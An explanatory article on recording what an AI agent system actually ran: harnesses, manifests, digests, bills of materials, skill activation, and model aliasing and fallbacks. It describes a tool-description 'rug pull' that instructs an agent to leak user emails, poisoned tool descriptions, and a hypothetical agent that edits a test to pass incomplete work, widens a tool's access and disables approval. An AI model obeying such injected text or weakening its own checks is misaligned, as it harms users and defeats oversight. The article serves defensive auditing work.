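# Knowing What an AI Agent System Actually Ran: Traceability, Reproducibility and Operational Intelligibility

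## What it means to know what an agent ran

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. People use agents to fix bugs, answer email, book travel and run scientific calculations, often without watching each step. Afterwards, somebody may need to establish which model and programs took part, what instructions they had, whose accounts they used and what they changed. An engineer needs this to investigate an accident, an auditor to sign off on work, and a scientist to decide whether to trust a result. But an agent has many parts, different people change them at different times, and the finished answer rarely shows which versions produced it.

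### Agents, harnesses, tool calls and runs

Definitions of "agent" vary in breadth. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) adopts the definition in the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which covers any automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts toward goals, arguably including a thermostat. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives a narrower definition that fits current systems better. It defines an agent as a large language model that, unlike a plain chatbot, can trigger actions through its output, such as running code or reading files, and receives the results as new input.

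The model only produces text. The *harness*, which some papers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that supplies its context, tools and permissions and runs the loop in which it acts. At each step the harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will see: instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents and a description of each available tool. A tool is an outside program that the model can invoke. Its description gives its name, says briefly what it does and specifies the form its arguments must take. The model may answer with a *tool call*, a structured piece of text that names one tool and fills in the arguments. The harness reads the call, runs the program and adds the result to the context, and the model takes another turn. A *run* is one execution of this process, from its start to its last action or stop.

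*Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes the harness from the environment and the platform. The environment is the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts, and the platform is the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent.

An ordinary request can set off more of this machinery than the user expects. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) discusses OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people host themselves and connect to their messaging apps. A user who asks it to summarise recent communications may expect it to read a few messages. It may read several channels, look up stored preferences, consult another connected account and write notes that later sessions will reuse, but the user gets a summary in either case.

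### Why the model's name does not identify the system

People usually refer to an agent by the name of its model, which leaves most of the system out. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, a study of what software platforms record when an AI system goes live, lists seven parts on which behaviour depends:

- source, the program code;
- model version;
- instructions, such as the standing text that developers put in front of every conversation;
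- retrieval configuration, which settles what documents the agent can search and how;
- tool definitions;
- runtime configuration, for instance how long the model may think;
- environment, the machine, files and network around the agent, and whether this is the test system or the live one.

Everything after the first item can change while the source stays the same.

In spring 2026 some users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them to the model. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks, from high to medium. On 26 March it shipped code meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, and the agent lost track of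 why it was doing things. On 16 April it added a line to the standing instructions that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words, and one of the tests it ran afterwards showed a 3% drop. In Azarang's terms these are a runtime configuration, a piece of source and an instruction. A customer who wrote "Opus 4.6" in a logbook every day from the start of March to 20 April would have recorded no change. Anthropic also had trouble seeing the problem, because each change reached a different slice of users on a different schedule and the company's internal tests did not at first reproduce it.

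The effect can be very large. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when its harness kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next and summarised long histories instead of dropping the oldest part. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, gives results for a later model under two harnesses. With the standard harness, the model scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. With a harness adapted to OpenAI's interface, it scored 98.0% and 98.6%. Because the effect of the effort setting depended so heavily on the harness, nobody can work out what each part contributes by looking at it separately.

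*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) concludes from variation of this sort that scores on long tasks do not support comparisons between models unless the harness is public. By contrast, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran three models under three harnesses each on long AI research tasks, and the models kept the same ranking throughout. The best of three attempts moved by at most 0.035 for any model, and the average of three by up to 0.055, so the harness mainly affected how steady the results were. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that which harness does best depends on the model and the benchmark. A likely reason for the disagreement is that ARC's standard harness is deliberately bare, while *Beyond Final Scores* used full coding products. Average effects are less informative than they seem for somebody reconstructing a single run, because a part that makes no difference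 in most runs may have changed the result of that one.

Azarang also notes that if the developers fix the model, keep the prompts with the code, retrieve nothing at run time and never alter the tools, the source determines everything else. The system can then be identified by a *digest* of the source, a short value computed from a file's content that changes if the content changes. In other cases, people tend to rely on labels, which can stay the same when what they refer to changes. On the hosting platform Vercel, for instance, a team's routing rules can change which model answers without a new deployment. None of the 47 delivery platforms in Azarang's survey recorded by default a digest covering the model version, instructions, tools and settings together, though 16 of the 27 that serve models or agents gave that bundle a version number.

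### Five questions about a run

Whoever reconstructs a run has five things to find out. The OpenClaw request gives an idea of what each involves.

- Which components executed? A *component* is any separately changeable part that can affect a run: the model, a prompt, a tool, a library, a policy, or a skill, which is a file of know-how that the harness loads into the context. For the summary these would include the model, the connector to each messaging app and perhaps a third-party skill that nobody remembers installing.
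- Under which assumptions? The agent took "recent" to mean some period or other, and took every channel within reach to be in scope. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, has weightier cases, such as a cyber-defence agent that acts on the assumption that a login was malicious. An assumption is seldom an event, so a log of events can be complete and still omit it.
- With which dependencies? Components rely on further libraries, data and outside services. A messaging company can alter its service on any day without anyone touching OpenClaw.
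- With whose credentials? Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that open accounts. One employee's token may open a workspace full of colleagues' messages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as a basic principle that people can establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation.
- With what consequences? Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a trial from its outcome. A booking agent may end by announcing that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

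A good answer to the last question does not answer the others. In an experiment in *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026), an agent took the same expected actions with two different document retrieval methods, so someone checking only the actions would have passed both. But the methods differed in whether the agent cited evidence that had no authority over the decision.

### Declared, resolved and observed

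Evidence about a run comes from three sources. The *declared configuration* is what should run. Developers write it in two parts, a *manifest*, which is a machine-readable declaration of the agent system's components, versions and permissions, and an *environment declaration*, which does the same for the software, files, network access and computing resources around it. The *resolved configuration* is the exact versions and settings the system has to select when the run begins, along with any later changes to them. The *observed execution* is what a recorder captured during the run.

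Suppose a manifest allows any 2.x version of a currency-conversion tool. The resolved configuration shows that the run loaded version 2.3. The *trace*, the ordered record of the run's steps, shows that the model never called the tool and did the conversion itself. All three records are accurate, but they contain different information. If somebody later finds a bug in version 2.3, the manifest can only identify this run as possibly affected. The resolved configuration confirms that the run loaded the faulty version and should be checked. The trace then nearly rules out any effect on the run, but not completely, because the tool's description was still in the model's context, where it took up room and may have influenced what the model did.

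Menzo and colleagues distinguish requested from resolved configuration and want both recorded for every trial. Their glossary describes the resolved configuration as what actually ran. The currency example suggests that this description is slightly imprecise, since loading a tool is different from using it. Their trial record would still show the difference, because it also keeps the full sequence of steps.

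A resolved configuration can also change during a run. In the Claude Code bug, a session behaved normally until it had been idle for an hour, and from then on it kept only its latest block of reasoning. A snapshot taken at the start of such a session would have been correct at the time but would have misled anyone who relied on it for the rest. The observed execution also has gaps, because a recorder captures only what it can access. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with the adapted harness, the provider's interface carried the model's reasoning from one request to the next in a form that the testers could not read.

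### Traceability, reproducibility and operational intelligibility

An *audit trail* consists of the declarations, the trace and the evidence of effects, linked so that a third party can reconstruct the run. People want three different things from an audit trail.

*Traceability* is the property that each action and effect can be linked to the components, inputs and authority behind it. Azarang quotes similar ideas from older standards. ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 refers to the degree to which relationships can be established between things such as requirements and system elements, and a control from the US standards institute NIST calls for security-relevant actions to be traceable to the entity on whose behalf they happen. Azarang's starting point was a release process that had approved a system based on fourteen evidence records, all of which left the field identifying the system under test empty.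 The only surviving identifier named a slot that was the same for two different releases. Jin and colleagues distinguish traceability from reliability, which is about whether the agent performs dependably, so an agent can be fully traceable and still behave badly.

*Reproducibility* means that a stated result can be obtained again from the preserved configuration, environment and evidence. Models generally generate text with some randomness, so even a fixed configuration can produce different results, and what counts as getting the result "again" depends on the kind of reproduction. Traceability does not require reproducibility. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) makes this point about software development, where an auditor has to see which input state, tool interactions and checks led to the accepted result but does not need the model to produce the same output again.

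*Operational intelligibility* has no settled definition. Here it means that the people responsible can understand from the record what ran and what to do next, in time to act. The closest established concept is probably Dykstra's operational understanding, which is knowing what the system is doing now, what state it has put the organisation in, and what a human should do next. Both depend on the person's role and the time available, and both aim at action. But operational understanding is something a person has, mostly while the system is still working, and Dykstra holds that an after-the-fact explanation cannot provide it. Operational intelligibility is a property of the record, and it still matters after the run has ended if there is a token to revoke or a message to retract. It also includes a little of what Dykstra separately calls assurance understanding, the grasp of what evidence supports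 a claim, because the reader's understanding has to come from the record.

Traceability, reproducibility and operational intelligibility can each hold without the others. In one hypothetical case, an agent works overnight and leaves forty thousand log entries, each linked to its component, input and authorisation. The engineer on call has ten minutes to decide whether to cut off the agent's access. The run is traceable, but the engineer can't make sense of it in that time. If the agent relied on web pages that have since changed, nobody can reproduce the run either.

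Suppose next that an agent with a fixed model and fixed software deletes two hundred customer records, using a password that the whole department shares. Rerunning the agent on a copy of the database deletes the same records every time. The result is therefore reproducible, but because the password is shared, no one can establish who authorised the original deletion.

The remaining case is a security dashboard with one clear sentence saying that the agent blocked a suspicious address and that a button undoes the block. The operator knows what happened and what to do, but the sentence links to no log, rule or earlier state. This case is less clear-cut because the operator understands the run only if the sentence is true, and has no way to check it. A model may well have written the sentence, and Dykstra warns that models write about as fluently without good grounds as with them.

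### The model's reasoning is a separate matter

None of the three requires explaining why the model made its choices, which is the aim of explainability and interpretability research. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that research, finds that most of it still deals with single outputs or fixed models, while an agent's risks depend on the whole course of a run.

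If an agent emails a confidential file to the wrong person, a good audit trail can show which file it retrieved, which tool sent it, whose account it went through and whether it arrived. The reason the model chose that recipient may remain unclear. Conversely, a complete record of the computation inside the model would not show whose token the harness had attached to the call, or that a caching bug had discarded the agent's earlier reasoning.

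Many traces contain text in which the model gives reasons for its actions. This text belongs in the record because later steps may have depended on it. It is evidence of what the model wrote, but much weaker evidence of what caused the actions. Dykstra points out that such explanations can be incomplete, made up afterwards, or unfaithful to the process that produced the output, and recommends that they refer to things the reader can inspect independently, such as file differences, test results and logs.

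## Manifests that declare the components and dependencies

Anyone reconstructing a run usually starts with the manifest, since it exists before the agent does anything. Ordinary software has had manifests for decades. A package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, includes a file listing its version, its licence and the packages it needs, and an installer reads that file to fetch those packages. An agent's manifest also has to cover instructions, tools and permissions.

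### From a draft to a stored file

Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025), in *AgentHub*, propose a registry where developers would publish agents and where people, or other agents, would look for them. Their design covers the whole path from a draft manifest to a stored one. Suppose a company wants to publish an agent that prepares expense claims. Its manifest might look like this (an invented example, with the digests cut short):

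```yaml
name: expense-agent
version: 1.4.0
model: example-model-latest
instructions:
  file: prompts/system.md
  digest: sha256:9c41...
tools:
  - name: currency-converter
    version: "2.x"
  - name: send-email
    version: "3.1.2"
    digest: sha256:07be...
permissions:
  read_files: [receipts/]
  network: [rates.example.com, mail.example.com]
  ask_first: [send-email]
```

In AgentHub's design the file then goes through these steps:

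1. The developer fills in the required fields. AgentHub's are a stable identifier, the agent's capabilities and the kinds of input and output it handles, the protocols for reaching it, its permissions and preconditions, its dependencies, its lifecycle state, and a policy on what evidence should back its claims. Anything peculiar to one ecosystem goes into optional extensions.
2. The registry checks the file against a *schema*, a formal description of which fields must be there and what form each must take. A manifest without a permissions field would fail. A manifest whose author forgot to list a tool would pass.
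3. The registry rewrites the file in *canonical form*. Two files can contain the same information but order their fields differently or use different spacing, and their digests would then differ. Fixed rules about such things turn both into the same sequence of bytes.
4. The registry computes the digest of those bytes.
5. The registry stores the file under its digest and never alters it. A correction becomes a new version with a new digest.

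Anyone who downloads the manifest can recompute its digest and compare it with the registry's. Information that has to change stays outside the file. AgentHub keeps an append-only log of when and why each version became active, deprecated, retired or revoked. An investigator could use it to check whether the registry had already revoked a version when the run loaded it. Test results go into separate evidence records, each tied to one version and one manifest digest, so nobody can pass off a test of version 1.3 as a test of 1.4.

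The registry mostly checks a manifest's form rather than whether its contents are true. The paper's sample manifest, for an agent that reviews code, contains the constraint "No direct writes to main branch". The registry can confirm that this constraint is text in the right place, but AgentHub does not run agents, so other software has to stop the agent from writing to that branch.

Much of this is still a plan. The roadmap schedules work on validation and canonical form for January to March 2026. The only experiment concerns search, with eight agents and 24 queries. Pautsch and colleagues intend to measure how long validation and signature checks take and how fast storage grows, but have no figures yet.

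### Why a digest identifies content and a label does not

A digest is the output of a cryptographic hash function such as the widely used SHA-256, which produces 256 bits for a file of any size. Digests are quick to compute, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same digest. So if the digest of an auditor's file matches the one recorded in March, the auditor has the same file that was recorded then.

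Whoever controls a label can change what it points to. "Latest" means the newest version at the time of the request, and "2.x" accepts any version 2 release, including future ones. Two runs of the expense agent a week apart could start from the same manifest, with the same digest, and load versions 2.3 and 2.4 of the converter. The digest correctly identifies the manifest in both cases, but the manifest only shows which version was requested, not which was loaded. An exact number such as 3.1.2 is better, though it relies on the publisher never reusing a number for different code.

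AgentHub has an operation that takes a version range and returns one exact version, and it is meant never to return a retired or revoked one. The resolved configuration should record the exact version returned.

*Pinning* means fixing an exact version, preferably with its digest. When every entry in a manifest has a digest, the manifest's own digest covers them all. If someone changes a comma in `system.md`, that file's digest changes, so its line in the manifest has to change, which changes the manifest's digest too. However, a pinned component gets no security fixes until someone updates the pin.

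Pins are also hard to maintain. Liu and Han (2026) set out to pin each of the three harnesses they compared in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, but their Claude Code runs span releases 2.1.259 to 2.1.280. They could report this range because they had kept the full release numbers; a record of only "Claude Code 2.1" would have hidden it.

Customers cannot hash some components because they never receive the files. They often call a hosted model through an alias that the provider can redirect to a different model, and a remote tool's program runs on someone else's machine. For these components, a manifest can hold a digest of what the harness received, such as the tool's description, but not of the model or program that produced it.

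### What to record about a harness

A registry can store any manifest, but someone still has to decide which fields matter. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) divide the harness into eight components in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*. They include a component only if it recurs across systems, has its own mechanism or way of failing, and could plausibly affect capability, safety, auditability or cost.

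| Component | What it controls | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | How the agent splits up a task, orders the steps and stops | Rules for looping, delegating and stopping |
| Context and memory | What the model sees, and what carries over between turns and sessions | How the harness assembles and shortens the context; where it keeps memory |
| Tool and action interfaces | Which actions exist and how model output becomes an action | The tools switched on, with their schemas |
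| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions and procedures | Where they come from, in what order they load, and when |
| Sandboxing | Which files, networks and processes the agent's code can reach | Mechanism, version, scope and exceptions |
| Permission model | Which actions are automatic, which need approval and which are off limits | The active mode, the rules, and which rule wins |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on the output, and records for diagnosis | The actual checks, what triggers them and who or what performs them |
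| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Checkpoints, retries and timeouts | Limits on time, resources and parallel work |

Sandboxing and permissions can fail separately, though many products would describe both as "security". An agent in a sound sandbox can still delete files inside it without authorisation, and an approval rule doesn't help once a process has escaped the sandbox. Anyone investigating a deletion needs to know which of the two failed. Operational knowledge and context also fail separately, since an agent with correct procedures can still go wrong because it retrieved an outdated document.

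By this standard, the expense agent's manifest is incomplete. It covers the tools, instructions and permissions, but not the agent's memory, when the agent stops, who checks the claims or how long a response may be.

The evidence for the eight components comes mostly from coding agents, and Gertler and colleagues present applying them to other kinds of agents as a hypothesis. The full specification also includes the harness's name and release, the model paired with it, and fields for how the configuration changes.

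### When the configuration changes during a run

A release manifest is enough only if the system doesn't change after release, and some agents can edit their own tools, instructions and settings. Gertler and colleagues give the example of an agent that edits a test so that it accepts incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, and finally turns off the approval step for that tool. Each edit may look minor, but together they give the agent more power and weaken the checks on it. The manifest still describes the release accurately, but a reader relying on it would think that somebody had approved the tool's last action.

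They therefore ask for five records. The release record describes what the developer shipped. A second lists which parts may change, which may not, and who can authorise a change. A run-start record captures the configuration when the run begins. This can differ from the release even if the agent edits nothing, because a customer may have picked another model or added project instructions. A change record logs each material change as it happens during the run, and a run-end record captures the final configuration and the outcome.

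A change is material if it alters any of the eight components, the paired model, or the ability to keep and reverse changes. Each entry in the record should give the old and new values, who or what asked for the change, who authorised it, how long it was in force and whether anyone reversed it. The record does not have to include every tool call, so it stays short.

Records of the settings at the start and end of a run cannot replace log entries for the changes in between. If the agent turned off approval, sent forty emails and turned approval back on, the start and end records would match. The log entries are only as reliable as the software that writes them, and an agent that can turn off approval may also be able to keep that change out of the log. The harness therefore has to write the entries somewhere the agent cannot edit and compare them with settings observed independently.

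Gertler and colleagues could complete the form's release fields for Claude Code from its public documentation. They found that the product itself produces none of the three run-level records, though its session logs, file differences and permission events allow a partial reconstruction.

HarnessCard, an earlier reporting template, is the most similar to this specification. It describes a harness once, at publication, and puts permissions and sandboxing in a single governance field. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes a separate template with almost the same name, "Harness Card", which has seven layers and is meant for benchmark submissions.

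*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) proposes that researchers publish the full record of the runs behind a score, the rule that turned those runs into a number, and a list of what the rule ignored. In an audit of 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating models, none reported the number of failed or skipped runs alongside the headline score. Masters and colleagues also re-graded saved outputs under different rules, and scores moved by up to 20.9 percentage points with no change to the agent. A rollout card can also hold a log of changes with old and new values, so Gertler and colleagues suggest adding their harness fields to the existing formats. That seems sensible, because explaining a score requires both the configuration and the scoring rule.

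### How much the harness affects results

One reason to record all this is that the harness affects scores, as the ARC-AGI-3 results already showed. The most striking figure Gertler and colleagues cite comes from *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from the production code of an iPhone app. Claude Opus 4.5 completed one of the 50 tasks (2%) in the open-source harness OpenCode and six (12%) in the commercial harness Cursor. The comparison did not match the two harnesses for compute, so Cursor may have done better partly by using more of it, and with so few successes luck may also have played a part.

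Newer experiments control more of this. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports results for every combination of three models and three harnesses on 100 coding tasks, with two runs per combination and a limit of 50 steps. Changing the harness for a given model moved the score by 8.5 to 13 points, compared with 2.5 to 5 points for changing the model within one harness. However, the weakest harness was deliberately bare and never compressed the context or retried a failed tool call, while the strongest checked its work after each step and could go back to an earlier state.

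*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) kept the harness and changed only a package of settings. In the control condition, the model received the whole conversation, and the run ended when the conversation no longer fitted in the context window. In the other condition, the harness shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the agent kept repeating itself. With a small window of 20,480 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) and the same time limit, the model solved 43 of 169 tasks in the control condition and 72 in the other. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the two conditions had similar results. The package helped mostly because the control runs kept filling the small window.

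Complete commercial and open-source harnesses differ much less in how many tasks they solve. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran three harnesses with two models on 50 tasks and found differences of 0 to 8 points, most of them too small to distinguish from zero. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40.

Liu and Han reran the same model in the same harness, a control that most studies lack. On 45 hard coding tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Switching between Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. No harness was best across all seven models. The most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash.

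A large harness effect is most likely when one harness lacks something basic or the model has few tokens to work with. The average effect between mature products is small, but particular pairings of model and harness can still perform badly. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's solve rate on a set of 445 tasks was 8 to 9 percentage points lower than that of the other two harnesses, probably because of a limit on the length of a single response. When the model hit the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue. OpenCode did not, and 34 of its attempts ended there, all but one in failure. With a different model, on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. A manifest that gave only the names of the model and harness would omit the length limit, which someone would need to know to explain the failures at that limit.

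Harnesses can also affect safety. Gertler and colleagues cite a preliminary finding from OpenAI that its models' tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall more than 100-fold under the production harness and instructions, compared with the research setup. The figure comes from one evaluation by the developer and can't be used to predict the effect of other harnesses.

### Bills of materials, from software to agents

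A manifest describes one system as its developer sees it. A *bill of materials* is an inventory of what the system contains, including the components its dependencies bring in. Software borrowed the idea from manufacturing. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, a company with bills of materials for its products can look up which of them contain it. US Executive Order 14028 formalized software bills of materials, and later versions for AI added models, datasets, prompts and settings.

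An agent's manifest also needs entries for its tools, skills, memory and control policies, and it needs to show how they connect. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program with two agents. A research agent can search the web and hand work to an operations agent, which can send email after approval. A plain list would include both agents and both tools, but it would not show that text from a web page can reach the email tool through the handoff, or that sending email requires approval.

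Their software reads an agent's source code and works out these connections. It produced inventories for 98 of 100 sampled projects, listing 2,295 components and 1,008 connections in total. A competing tool listed 3,615 entries, mostly models and software packages, but no connections. The method works only for programs written with one of five common frameworks, and not for finished products such as Claude Code or OpenClaw. It also finds everything the program allows, so it can show that the research agent could have sent an email but not that it did.

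Tool descriptions should have their own entry in the manifest, because the model reads them when it decides what to do. Agents reach many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface to the servers that offer them. In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) extend the bill of materials for these servers to cover each tool's description, the form of its arguments, whether it reads sensitive data or sends data out, and what validation and logging it has. They tested whether these entries alone could reveal common mistakes, such as a description that contains an instruction like "always send to" some address. The check had an F1 score of 0.727 on four kinds of mistake. F1 combines missed cases with false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither. Detecting two other kinds, in which one tool's output or the text in an image flows into another tool, required a trace of the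 run.

### Installed, exposed, activated and used

Most bills of materials describe what a system contains, so they leave open which parts took part in a given run. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agent Skills*, propose a *Skill-BOM* for a single run. It would link each skill's identity, version and source to what happened to it in that run. A skill can get as far as any of four stages:

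- Installed: the files are somewhere the harness can find them. An inventory shows this.
- Exposed: the harness has put the skill's name and short description into the context, so the model can choose it. A saved copy of the context shows this.
- Activated: the harness has loaded the full instructions, or applied the skill's code to the run. A loading event in the log shows this.
- Used: the agent did something that the skill called for. The trace may show this, for instance if the agent ran one of the skill's scripts.

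Xia and colleagues illustrate the gap between the last two with a skill for handling PDF files. In a published example, Claude opens the skill's main file and then a second file about forms. This proves that the instructions were in the context, but not that Claude followed them. Even if the output matches what the skill prescribes, the model might have produced the same output without the instructions.

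This distinction helps when someone finds a malicious skill. If the harmful text is in the short description, every run that exposed the skill needs review, even if the model never activated it. If the text is in the full instructions, the review should start with runs that activated the skill. If it is in a script, the review should start with runs that executed the script. A company with only an inventory would have to suspect every run on every machine where the skill was installed.

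Nobody has built the complete Skill-BOM. Xia and colleagues based the idea on parts that exist separately, such as logs of which skill an agent invoked and lists of installed skills with their digests. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026), for example, presents software that writes an inventory of skills in CycloneDX, a standard format for bills of materials. When Xia and colleagues compared eight systems with their recommended architecture, 14 of the 15 gaps they found were in the part that records evidence and feeds it back. They also warn that an incomplete record can falsely reassure readers, who may take a missing entry to mean that a skill played no role.

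### Stale manifests, hidden dependencies and changed tools

The most common failure is that the manifest goes out of date as the system changes. Liu and Han cite research showing that popular harnesses publish more than two releases a day, and no one will update a separate document by hand at that rate. Gertler and colleagues recommend generating the system's description from its actual configuration with each release. This removes copying errors, but the generator can only describe settings it can access, and it may run inside a system that the agent can alter.

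Other dependencies never reach the manifest because they appear only at runtime. OpenCode's search tools download a program the first time an agent uses them. Liu and Han discovered this when the download failed in their experiment, which had no internet access, and they had to install the program beforehand. With internet access, the download would have gone unnoticed. Wang and colleagues add that a program may assemble its prompt as it runs, keep memory behind a framework's own functions, or reach a powerful tool only through a chain of other agents. Reading the source code reveals some of these connections, but the harness has to record each download and new tool during the run to capture what was actually added. The manifest should mark where such additions are allowed.

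The most dangerous failure is what security researchers call a *rug pull*, in which a tool changes after someone has approved it. A user connects the expense agent to a currency server, reads the converter's harmless description and approves it. The harness stores the approval under the tool's name. A week later the server sends a new description under the same name, containing an instruction to include the user's recent emails in each request "for verification". The harness puts the new text into the model's context, and the old approval still applies.

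Poisoned descriptions sometimes work on current models. Hao and Tan tested four models and found that manipulated tool descriptions or schemas led to a confirmed violation in 22.6% of runs. Those tests did not involve a change after approval, but the model receives the same text whether the manipulation happens before or after approval.

The remedy is to attach the approval to a digest of the tool's description and argument schema. Whenever the server lists its tools, the harness recomputes the digest and requires new approval if it has changed. Bhardwaj describes a security tool, MCPShield, that detects tampering with tool-server configurations by keeping a file of their SHA-512 digests. These checks cover only what the server sends. The operator of a remote server can change the code behind a tool without changing its description, and every digest on the customer's side will still match.

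### Trade secrets

Companies have reason to resist describing their harnesses in detail, since competitors could copy the design choices this exposes, such as carefully tuned instructions. A harness is worth protecting if a model does much better in it than in another.

Gertler and colleagues propose that the company publish the structure of the record, with digests in place of the private prompts and source code. The company keeps the originals, and an authorised auditor can ask for them, recompute the digests and confirm that these are the files the public record refers to. Outsiders can tell whether the instructions changed between two dates without seeing what they said. Rollout cards similarly let a publisher withhold part of a record if the card declares what is missing and why. The software bill of materials is an encouraging precedent, because partial disclosure in a fixed format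 proved useful there.

One remaining technical problem is that a digest hides a long prompt well but is poor at hiding a setting with only a few possible values. If reasoning effort can only be low, medium or high, anyone can hash the three words and see which one matches, so the company has to mix in a random value before hashing and keep that value for the auditor as well. Digests also don't show how important a change is, since correcting a typo and deleting a safety rule both produce an entirely new value. Finally, a match proves that the auditor has the file named in the record, but not that the system ran it.

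Other problems are institutional. Somebody has to decide who counts as an authorised auditor, how long companies must keep the originals, and what happens if a company says it has lost them. Gertler and colleagues found duties to document systems in the AI laws of the European Union, Colorado, South Korea and California, but no common record for harnesses. They expect leaderboards to press for disclosure by refusing entries without it, and large customers to do so by making it a condition of purchase. A large customer might get access to the originals by contract, but a member of the public harmed by the agent would have only the digests unless a court or regulator could order the company to produce the originals.

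## Establishing which model answered

Customers cannot hash the weights of a hosted model, so an investigator who wants to know which model wrote an answer has to rely on the server's own report, statistical tests of the answers or, in rare cases, evidence from the provider's hardware.

### How a request reaches a different model

The most common cause is an alias that now points to a different model. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that "chat-latest" was pointed to a newer model in August 2026. A name's format does not show whether the model behind it can change. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-6` always refers to the same weights, while `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated version of that model.

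Harnesses also add their own aliases. In Claude Code, "opus" means Opus 5.5 for customers who connect directly to Anthropic and Opus 4.6 for those who use Microsoft Foundry, as Anthropic's *Model configuration* explains. Claude Code can also replace a pinned model name with an alias. If a user who connects directly to Anthropic had saved the exact name `claude-fable-5` in their personal settings, newer releases change it to "fable", which currently means Fable 5.1, and show the note "(auto-updated)" once.

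A routing service can also change which host or model answers a request. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many model hosts, by default spreads requests for one model across several hosts and favours cheap ones. Customers can also name a fallback model, and OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* explains that any error can trigger it, including a busy server or an overlong prompt.

If an automated safety check declines a request to Claude Fable 5, another model such as Opus 4.8 can answer instead. Anthropic turns this fallback on by default in its apps, but customers who call the model from their own software have to configure it. After a fallback, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the second model for about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the checks also cover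 files, search results and other material the user didn't type. So if an agent opens a web page that triggers a check, it may finish its run on a different model.

Even the right model can behave differently from one host to another. Hosts often compress the weights by storing each number with fewer bits, which saves money and slightly changes the output. They may also add their own instructions before the customer's or turn off the model's reasoning. Whether the result still counts as the same model depends on what the provider promised. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang et al., 2026), a method for auditing coding agents, treats the official 8-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B as honest service and the official 4-bit version as a substitute.

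### What the caller can record

| Item | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Requested name | What the harness asked for | What the name pointed to that day, and whether a fallback answered |
| Returned model identifier | What the server reported | Whether the report is true |
| Backend fingerprint, where the provider offers one | Whether the provider reported a change in its serving system | What changed |
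| Time of the request | When the call took place, which can be matched with a published history of an alias | Anything the provider changed without announcing it |
| Endpoint (the address called) | Which company received the request | Where that company sent it |
| Settings, such as reasoning effort | What the harness requested | Whether the server applied them |

The returned identifier is the most useful of these with an honest provider, but a recorder can easily save the wrong one. If Anthropic is sending an answer in pieces and a fallback takes over halfway, the opening message still contains the requested model's name, and the second model's name comes later. A recorder that keeps only the opening message will log the wrong model. A turn that goes straight to the fallback has no handoff marker, though the identifier and the usage record still show which model answered. Inspect, the UK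 AI Security Institute's testing software, handles both situations. It logs the requested model, the model that answered and the number of fallbacks for each test case, as the institute's *Fallbacks* describes.

A model identifier can stay the same when the service behind it changes. Anthropic warns that its request router, safety checks and sampling logic can change while the weights stay fixed. Some providers also return a `system_fingerprint`, which Microsoft tells customers to use to monitor backend changes. But the server writes both values, so a dishonest reseller can copy the expected identifier into every response.

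### An audit of resold access

Some customers buy model access from resellers because the official service is too expensive or unavailable in their country. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied resellers that use their own accounts with the model companies and do not disclose where they send requests. The researchers started from the code published with papers at two 2024 conferences, then searched GitHub for the resellers' addresses. They found 17 services in use across 187 research papers.

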